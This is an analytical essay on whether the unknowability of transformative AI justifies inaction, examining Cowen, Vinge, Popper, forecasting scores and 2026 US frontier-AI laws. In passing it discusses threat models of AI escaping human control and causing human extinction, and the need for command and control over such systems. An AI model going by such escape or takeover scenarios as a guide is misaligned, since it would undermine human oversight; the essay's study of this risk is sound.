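# Arguments from unknowability to inaction in debates about transformative AI

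## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

An argument from unknowability holds that, because nobody can know what transformative artificial intelligence (AI) will bring, we should take no special measures against its dangers and should attend to present, practical matters instead.

The best-known example is a 2023 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to it, reduces the reasoning to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it will be fine. This summary is close, but it replaces the argument's conclusion, which is advice to take no special measures, with a prediction. A person can give that advice without believing the prediction, for instance because they think nobody can design a measure against a danger that nobody can describe. An objection that refutes the prediction may therefore not refute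 the advice.

Suppose a traveller is about to board a plane that nobody has inspected. The airline is new, and the staff cannot say whether the plane is fit to fly. A companion says that since nobody knows whether the plane is safe, there is no point in asking for an inspection, and they may as well board. Most people would think that not knowing is a reason to ask for one. The parallel with transformative AI is not entirely fair, because planes in general are known to crash rarely, and transformative AI has no comparable record. (Astral Codex Ten avoids this problem by using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.) The traveller can also stay at the gate, whereas people dispute what the equivalent would be for AI.

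### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether for better or worse. This definition is based on effects, while the more common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is usually defined by abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Such a system could exist for years before it changed society much, if firms were slow to use it. Less general systems might also together transform society.

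Forecasts vary greatly with the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. So a person who calls the future of AI unpredictable needs to say which development they mean, and whether they mean its date or its outcome. The argument from unknowability requires the outcome to be unpredictable, whether or not the date is. Someone quite unsure when transformative AI will arrive could still have good reasons to expect trouble when it does.

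### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

"Nobody knows" covers at least three situations. In a situation of *risk*, in the technical sense, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A gambler who bets on a fair die does not know which face will come up, but knows that there are six and that each has one chance in six. (Elsewhere the word "risk" keeps its ordinary meaning of possible harm.)

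RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) applies the term *deep uncertainty* to areas where the people concerned "do not know or agree on the relationships among actions, consequences, and probabilities". In the first weeks of a new disease, for example, doctors can list the questions that matter, such as whether it passes between people, how many of the infected die, and whether closing schools would slow it. But they have no agreed figure for any of them, and they may not agree on a model that would produce one.

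*Unawareness* means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes at all. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 were thinking about fire and poisoning, and chose those gases because they caused neither. Damage to the ozone layer did not occur to them, so they never judged how likely it was. A careful person can add "something else" to a list of possible outcomes, but cannot say how good or bad it would be, which makes it hard to use in any calculation. Lempert, who wrote the RAND paper, treats unawareness as normal and asks how experts should advise when they and the decision-makers are both "sure to be surprised".

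Debates about AI involve much deep uncertainty and some unawareness, and it is easy to confuse the two. Legislators have already named some possible outcomes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares American and international rules. All the US bills it examines cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that AI commits with minimal human control, and most also cover the loss of human control over AI. Legislators have no agreed probability for these outcomes, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty. A defender of the argument who wants to rely on unawareness has to point to something beyond this list.

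### Expected value, with one probability and with a range

The usual tool for choosing under risk is *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent probability and would cause a loss of 100, in any unit. A safety measure would halve that probability but would itself cause a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 without the measure and 0.05 × 100 + 1 = 6 with it, so the measure is worth taking. In general, if the probability of the disaster is p, the measure reduces the expected loss by 50p − 1, which is above zero whenever p is more than 2 per cent.

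One reply to total ignorance is to assign a probability anyway. Astral Codex Ten recommends 50 per cent for a statement about which one knows nothing, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This makes calculation possible, but it treats a meaningless sentence the same as the toss of a coin known to be fair. A *range of probabilities* distinguishes these cases. It replaces the single number with a set of probability assignments, all compatible with the evidence. For the fair coin the set contains only 50 per cent, while for the bloxors it runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

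With a range, each option has a spread of expected values, and what happens next depends on where the range lies. Here is the same measure under three different states of ignorance:

| Probability of the disaster | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Net saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 | 1.05 to 1.5 | −0.95 to −0.5 |
| 3% to 30% | 3 to 30 | 2.5 to 16 | 0.5 to 14 |
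| 0.5% to 30% | 0.5 to 30 | 1.25 to 16 | −0.75 to 14 |

With a range of 3 to 30 per cent, the highest estimate is ten times the lowest, but the choice is the same throughout because the measure is better than inaction at every probability in the range. The two columns of losses overlap only when losses at different probabilities are compared, and the proper comparison holds the probability fixed. With a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent, the measure is worse at every probability. Only the range from 0.5 to 30 per cent crosses the 2 per cent line, and there expected value is not enough to settle the choice without a further rule. That is not a reason to reject the measure, so anyone who argues for inaction on this basis has to supply the further rule and defend it.

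A harder problem is that we may not know whether the measure would halve the probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 20 per cent chance gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change it. Suppose the same measure instead raised the probability by half, say by driving the work to less careful developers. At 10 per cent, the expected loss with the measure would then be 0.15 × 100 + 1 = 16, worse than the 10 expected without it. Being sure that the danger is large would therefore not settle whether to adopt the measure. An argument from unknowability is much harder to answer when it concerns the effects of measures rather than the size of the danger.

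### What "inaction" can mean

The advice to do nothing special is also several pieces of advice, and the argument may succeed for one and fail for another.

Inaction can mean *no new rules*. The argument is probably strongest here, because a rule binds many people, imposes burdens from the first day and may be hard to repeal, while its benefits depend on a guess about what the technology will do. The argument's strength still depends on the rule, since justifying a duty to report accidents takes far less guesswork than justifying a ban.

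Inaction can mean doing *no research* into the dangers. Ignorance is ordinarily a reason to do research, so the argument from unknowability would have to show more than that nobody knows the answer yet. It would have to show that the outcome is unknowable in principle, or that research would come too late or do harm of its own.

Inaction can mean *no preparation*: no emergency plans, no trained staff in government and no agreed list of warning signs. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a crisis while still arguing about how probable it is. They also think, without contradiction, that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they show up in the market, while agencies should already be drawing up plans for the early arrival of AGI.

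Finally, it can mean *no personal concern*. A bus driver with no say over AI may reasonably give it little thought, but we can't infer from this what a minister or the head of an AI company should do.

### What is being decided in late 2026

Governments in the United States are choosing among these options now. California's SB 53 already requires developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rule-making power to a new state office, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first in any state to require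 independent safety audits, though the audit requirement itself starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. Six companies have also made a voluntary pledge to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will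 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

These measures require very different amounts of foresight. A company can publish a safety framework by writing down what it fears and what it does about it, but a regulator that licenses models has to recognise a dangerous one before its release. So far the states have mostly enacted measures that require little foresight. CSIS found that the heaviest approaches failed while more moderate ones became law, and California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required a means of shutting models down. Arguments from unknowability in this debate are therefore mainly about whether to go beyond disclosure to audits, licences and limits.

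The experts whom legislators might consult disagree widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who regard today's AI as overhyped, people who regard it as a powerful but manageable technology like steam or electricity, and people who think it may lead to systems that escape human control, possibly with existential consequences. More information does not reliably resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that even people who have similar training, share an employer and study the same evidence often disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and that differing definitions explain only part of this. Some people inside the industry are worried too. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to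 develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Astral Codex Ten put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent in 2023, and cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures are old, but they all exceed the 2 per cent threshold in the toy calculation above, so people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree about what to do.

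This report tests the argument's steps in order. It first writes the argument out in full, because the two-sentence version leaves out premises. It then examines how much about transformative AI is in fact unknown, and the step from not knowing to expecting no harm. Next, it defines "doing nothing", since a decision rule can only compare options that someone has described, and asks which rule fits when probabilities are missing. It then covers precaution and the burden of proof, followed by the case for waiting until there is more evidence, and the claim that an unknowable future leaves only the present to attend to. Finally, it looks at past dangers that nobody could assess at the time, to check how such reasoning has fared in practice.

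## Writing the argument out with all its premises

In September 2026 the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and told people to "be evidence based" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Nothing about what anyone should do follows from this remark alone, though a listener could easily conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Hinton had told CNN a month earlier that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. Both men think that nobody can work out the number, but only Huang thinks that this is a reason to stop talking about it, so their disagreement must lie in some further premise.

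### The standard form

To find the missing premises, we can start from the conclusion and ask what a person would have to believe for the stated reason to lead there. It is best to add the weakest claims that do the job, since the speaker may not hold the stronger ones. For the argument from unknowability, the result is roughly this:

1. Nobody can know the outcome of transformative AI.
2. What nobody can know gives no reason to act.
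3. Doing nothing special is possible, and it is acceptable.
4. People can know about present matters.
5. Therefore, people should take no special measures about transformative AI and should attend only to present matters.

Speakers almost always say that nobody can know the outcome, and they often add that present problems are better understood. Both claims sound modest. Speakers usually leave unstated the premises that an unknown outcome gives no reason to act and that doing nothing is possible and acceptable.

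Yet the argument fails without either of these. The journalist Jonathan Cook also starts from the premise that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, but in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* (2026) he says it seems wise to assume it would care no more about us than we do about ants or spiders. This may be no better as reasoning, since Cook fills the gap with a pessimistic assumption, but it shows that ignorance of the outcome can go with either conclusion, depending on what else a person believes.

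The premise about doing nothing is just as important. If the unknown gives us no reason to act, it gives us no reason to refrain either, just as a walker at an unmarked fork has no reason to go either way. To get from "no reason to act" to "do not act", we need a default option that requires no defence of its own. President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" sounds like such a default, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as insisting that AI development must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. If that is right, the law stays where it is while the technology moves.

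The argument also works only if "know" has the same sense throughout. If knowing means being certain, then nobody knows the outcome, but it doesn't follow that there is no reason to act. People buy insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down. If not knowing means having no relevant information at all, it is much more plausible that an unknown outcome gives no reason to act. But the claim that nobody can know the outcome is then very strong, and a few failed predictions don't establish it.

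The premise that unknown outcomes give no reason to act applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If nobody can know what transformative AI will bring, then the possibility that it will cure diseases is no reason to build it. Anyone who wants to build it for its benefits needs a further argument.

### Cowen's post, passage by passage

*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Cowen, 2023) offers such an argument, so it fits the standard form less well than one might expect. Cowen begins by accepting that AI is a transformational technology. He writes that most living Americans have known only a world in which America was dominant and technology did not change radically, and that AI will end at least the second of these conditions. He expects a great deal of disruption, and he expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad". He makes this forecast before he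 says that nobody can forecast.

Cowen's evidence is that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that people did no better with fossil fuels or fire. But he also uses these examples to argue that going ahead was worth it. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, he says, and although it also gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler and may have played a part in the Wars of Religion, anyone redoing history would still take it "in a heartbeat". These two uses of the examples are in tension. If past technologies are a guide to whether AI will be good on balance, the outcome is not wholly unknowable, and if they are not, it does not matter that fire turned out well. Cowen could reasonably answer that a track record may show roughly how things will turn out without showing the details, but that is a forecast from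 past cases, and others can dispute which cases are relevant. *Thinking about Life with AI*, a reply on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, makes the related point that the claim that AI will be as unpredictable as fire or printing is "itself a bold prediction".

Cowen also makes an exception for the short term, which he says people can predict, "albeit imperfectly". How much he concedes by this depends on how soon AI transforms society. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the same period. Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Cowen does not say where the short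 term ends, but ten years is much closer to it than the centuries over which printing had its effects.

From the failure of past predictions he concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the correct response, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". An agnostic withholds judgement, however, and "pretty unlikely" is a judgement. It may well be right about any one detailed story, because every detail makes a story less probable, and this holds for the cheerful stories too. But human extinction is not one detailed story. It covers every way in which AI could bring extinction about, and many unlikely ways can add up to a considerable probability. (Astral Codex Ten's objection to this step belongs with the question whether not knowing is a reason to expect no harm.)

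The next passage gets less attention and is probably better. Cowen thinks that arguing about the future makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is easy to put into words ("boom!"), while a good future depends on many things fitting together in ways nobody can spell out. At some point, he says, one's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no single mind could possess all the knowledge a society runs on, and the philosopher Karl Popper held that nobody could predict the course of history. Cowen's claim about bias gives us some reason to lower the estimates of people who have spent years thinking about doom, but no reason to stop estimating, since we can adjust an estimate for bias. Cowen also attributes the bias to destruction being easier than creation. If that is true of the world, and not only of arguments, it supports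 the pessimists.

He then considers the objection that the plane we are boarding may not be safe. He replies that the stability of recent decades is going to end anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option, and the question is whether we "at least get something for our trouble". He does not claim that ignorance makes the flight safe. He denies that we can do nothing, at least if that means keeping things as they were. (Whether he is right depends on what counts as doing nothing, which a later section covers.) The standard argument for inaction depends on there being a safe default and Cowen's depends on there being none, so showing that the default is unsafe refutes the standard argument but not Cowen's.

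He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI would make intelligence more freely available, could help with other threats to humanity's survival, and might prolong American dominance. He thinks waiting would mean a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation, since countries cannot even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He adds that a civilisation that turns away from more intelligence lacks self-confidence. Apart from this last point, which is about character, his reasons are forecasts about technology and world politics, the kind of thing he says other people cannot foresee. At least one of these forecasts, about international cooperation, is now in dispute. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks with China about avoiding shared AI dangers could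 be productive, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story.

Nor does Cowen recommend total inaction. He supports "constructive work on the problem of alignment" and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. So he can't believe that an unknowable outcome gives no reason to do anything. He seems to believe something narrower, that it gives no reason to halt or slow the technology, while work that improves the technology is worth doing as it would be for any other. His argument then looks more like this:

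1. Nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term outcome of AI, so no specific scenario deserves much weight.
2. The old stability is ending whatever we do.
3. AI offers large benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
4. Therefore, America should go ahead, and people should work on alignment along the way.

Only the opening line is about unknowability, and it would not support the conclusion alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, grants much of the rest. In his *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he agrees that we are going ahead with AI and that America must beat China, then asks which measures would be smart. He argues that AI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made, that its makers need reliable command and control over it, and that they are not on track to have it. A person can therefore accept that AI is coming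 regardless and still want special measures. Aschenbrenner adds that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable, and was wrong.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that by September 2026 Cowen had also begun challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice such people gave him was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it may then kill everyone, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the lack of such bets is weak evidence of what people know.

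### Five versions in practice

"Nobody knows, so leave it alone" is often shorthand for a different argument, and sometimes for several. Public statements multiplied in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) dismisses his call as "nonrational". Huang alone made three arguments within a few days. He gave a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030 and urged governments to use existing laws instead of new ones (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). On Klein's programme he asked for evidence in place of predictions. He also called existential fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). The first two arguments do not fit together well, because if 10 per cent is unscientific for lack of evidence, zero needs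 evidence too. Huang did offer some evidence for his figure, saying that the doomsayers' "track record is horrible".

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) is the fullest statement of the view that discussing existential risk from AI is a distraction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers published it as a reply soon after a group of leading experts had called for reducing the risk of extinction by AI to be a global priority. They start from the fact that attention and money are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, so a law about superintelligence may take the place of one about surveillance, disinformation or the effect of AI on workers. They compare AI with an asteroid strike, a real danger to our species on which we spend little because it is improbable.

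They also call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". They expect "checkpoints", such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, to show in advance when the danger is becoming credible, which is a reason to wait for evidence. They also appeal to unknowability, arguing that the further ahead we forecast, the more the unknowns multiply, until planning around the forecasts becomes impractical. But their case about limited attention doesn't depend on this argument.

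Kratsios says that companies that think their own technology is unsafe can simply stop, and that nobody needs to force them. This is close to saying that the state must not act on the danger, but he also says that the government has sufficient tools and has used them before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a stricter version, that governments should not base policy on probabilities that nobody can justify. Their version comes up again under the evidence and the burden of proof.

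That leaves cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an act's total consequences are better than, worse than or equal to those of its alternative. Cowen comes closest to this position among well-known writers, but he recommends taking the plunge, and someone who was truly clueless could not recommend that either.

| Version | Claim | Holder and text | What the dispute turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
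| The danger is improbable | Catastrophe is too unlikely to plan for | Huang, in Revell: "0% chance" by 2030 | How good the evidence for a low probability is |
| The state may not act on it | Government has no business forcing companies to stop | Kratsios, in 凤凰网科技: worried companies can stop by themselves | What justifies coercion, and whether companies will stop unforced |
| Wait for evidence | Predictions are no basis for policy | Huang, in Scribner: "be evidence based" | Whether the evidence will come in time |
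| We are clueless | Nobody can tell what acting would lead to | Cowen: "No one can foresee those futures!" | Whether anyone can foresee some effects of some measures |
| It distracts | Attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms | Richards and colleagues: "finite attention" | Whether the two really compete |

Only the argument from cluelessness is entirely an argument from unknowability. People who argue for waiting for evidence assume that evidence can arrive, so they think the outcome is currently unknown rather than unknowable.

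### Two errors of reconstruction

A common error is to attack the case for total inaction, which nobody in the table defends. Cowen pays for alignment research. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue and object only to making it a global priority. Huang told Klein that if the labs insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", as Ruberry reports. Trump came closer when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but his vice-president, JD Vance, said on the same day that the administration was "concerned" and wanted to "regulate smartly", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Vance complained that companies begging for regulation felt like "a Trojan horse", which is a worry about the effects of rules. A few days later Trump promised to do nothing that might stifle AI, but in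 the same announcement he created an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to incidents of AI out of control, 凤凰网科技 reports. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, has as one of its themes the difference between "AI safety" and "AI doom", and a critic of AI doom need not oppose AI safety.

Astral Codex Ten makes a milder form of this mistake. It turns Cowen's advice into a prediction, and it does not quote his lines on alignment work or on the end of stasis. A reader who knows Cowen only from the reply would miss both the limits of his conclusion and his answer to the plane objection.

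The other error is to treat a claim that the danger is small as a claim that it is unknowable. When reporters asked Trump in September 2026 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He has also called himself "the Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026). Someone who calls the danger a hoax is claiming to know something about it. Similarly, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. We can say quite a lot about what an overcrowded Mars would be like. Ng's point was that evil AI was too remote a problem to be worth working on, and answering him requires evidence about how remote it is.

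Telling people like this that uncertainty is not safety does not answer them, because they do not claim to be uncertain. They do owe us evidence for the low probability. Richards and colleagues supply some. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these at present and still depends on people for its power and chips. A critic can check each of these claims. If a speaker offers nothing comparable and answers "nobody knows" when asked for reasons, it is fair to attribute the argument from unknowability to them, including the premises they left out.

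## Checking how much about transformative AI is unknown

People who say that nobody can know the outcome of transformative AI usually support the claim with little more than a few failed predictions. Better arguments include one about minds greater than ours, one about the growth of knowledge, and one about the probabilities that forecasters assign to human extinction.

### Vinge's wall

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He argued that animals solve new problems little faster than natural selection does. Humans can try out actions in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would put us in a world as different from the human past as we are from the lower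 animals. These machines would also design their own successors, faster and faster, and at that point "our old models must be discarded". Vinge said science-fiction writers noticed the difficulty early because their job was to extrapolate, and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

We can put the argument more strongly than Vinge did. Most of what we know about how societies change is about what people want, what frightens them, and how long they take to learn a trade or change their minds. If people no longer make most of the decisions, much of this knowledge no longer applies. This gives us a reason, beyond the record of failed forecasts, why forecasting should be harder this time than it was with printing.

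Vinge himself predicts a good deal. He says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He expects automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and competition to defeat any attempt to forbid the technology, and he names the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result. He writes "I have only analogies to point to" only about the period afterwards. He also doesn't recommend inaction. He argues that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" because they set the process off, though he admits that it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. A defender of inaction can use that admission, since it concerns the effects of measures rather than the size of the danger.

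In one analogy, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. Critics replied that a dog fails to understand us because it can hardly think in abstractions. People can, and they have sciences of minds, computation and economic behaviour that apply to more than humans. The analogy is therefore a weak basis for saying that we would understand nothing about a superhuman mind, though we might still not understand it well.

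The economist Robin Hanson questioned Vinge's use of the word "unknowable". By September 1998, he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally, and found it hard to object to Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable" (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*). They still disagreed about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson understood Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in growth.

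The second fact is weaker evidence now than it was in 1998, because those computers carried out calculations that people had set them, and the question today is what happens when machines do the research. In this exchange, Vinge wrote that his intuition still supported the strong claim, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that human minds could understand superhuman ones in a general way. He gave the label "very credible" to the milder claim that a superhuman world would be less knowable than the past. That claim is a reason for wide error bars, but it would take a separate argument to show that there is no reason to act.

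### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper's argument that history is unpredictable does not depend on superhuman machines. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the version in the preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that we cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of history. He found the second premise convincing in itself, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. McDonough illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day, and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

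Transformative AI seems to make this argument stronger. If machines come to do much of the world's research, history will depend even more on discoveries nobody has made yet.

But Popper immediately added that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction. He limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he distinguished conditional predictions, about what will follow if a certain event occurs, from unconditional prophecies, which announce an event with no "if" attached. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive. But most of science consists of conditional predictions, and Popper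 thought that social science could make them too. For example, researchers looking for a vaccine can predict that a working one would reduce deaths before they know which molecule will work.

Policy depends mainly on conditional predictions. It would help a minister deciding whether to require safety audits to know what audits find, how companies respond to them, and what happens to systems that nobody audits. The minister doesn't need to know what the world will look like in 2060. Some of the questions about audits may also be too hard to answer, but Popper's argument doesn't show that they are.

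Popper, too, concluded that we should act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means pursuing one specific goal at a time, watching for unintended effects, and correcting course. He based this explicitly on the premise that we cannot know what the future will be like. His approach counts equally against sweeping plans to regulate AI and sweeping plans to remake society with it. It also depends on being able to correct mistakes, which is possible with a clumsy reporting rule but not with human extinction.

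### Knowing who will win

An example from chess partly answers both Vinge and Popper. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent player if one has no idea what he will do next. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move they can find, so they guess the same way for both. Believing that Kasparov is stronger seems to make no difference to their guesses.

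We can expect a smarter player to win even when we can't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so its programmers had to give up predicting its play in order to build a better player than themselves. As they became surer of its strength, they became less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*, and the article of that title presents it as a rejection of the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

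We can sometimes foresee what a discovery will achieve without knowing what the discovery is. A follower of Popper might object that a chess program creates no new knowledge, but Kasparov created some when he found ideas during games that nobody had seen before, and spectators could still predict that he would beat them.

The chess example has limits. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had built it to, but much of the disagreement about transformative AI is over what the systems will try to do. The example supports the conditional claim that a system far more capable than we are will probably get its way if its aims conflict with ours. It doesn't show how likely such a conflict is. Spectators can also judge Kasparov by thousands of past games, and a chess game has two sides, fixed rules and three possible results, whereas people forecasting what will happen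 to a society have nothing comparable to rely on.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that is narrower than Vinge's or Popper's and harder to answer. They object to governments relying on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but not to forecasting in general or to putting probabilities on unique events. They say a forecaster can defend a number to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, and they find that forecasts of extinction by AI have none of these. They also hold that a state must be able to justify coercion to the public, which is a point about the burden of proof.

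Past cases support a forecast when they form a *reference class*, a set of similar events with known results. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on the records used. Political events are harder to forecast this way. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class would give a different probability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction caused by AI far harder still to forecast. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

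A theory can substitute for past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how much computing a human-level system would need, based on guesses about how much the brain does. That estimate is much less reliable, and it does not address loss of control.

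Without past cases or a theory to base it on, a probability is a judgement, and listeners have to rely on the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the record doesn't help with such forecasts. Being good at predicting elections, for example, doesn't make someone credible on whether aliens will land within a year. Even where skill does carry over, they say, ordinary scoring cannot detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers.

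They show this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always reports the true figure. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is plainly better. How many forecasts must we score to have a 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead?

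F's advantage over G depends partly on the scoring rule. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If ε is G's floor (here 0.01), F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε. These make up a fraction ε of the total, and even there G is only slightly wrong. Averaged over all forecasts, F's advantage is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and about ε³/3, or 0.0000003, on the Brier score.

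An advantage this small is hard to distinguish from luck. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a typical error of √(0.1/N). F's lead is detectable only if it is larger than that error, so N has to grow in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and about a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable".

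That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on every event with a true probability above 1 per cent, so the luck on those events cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent, so a contest made up entirely of such events could expose G with about 1,000 questions, which is a lot but feasible.

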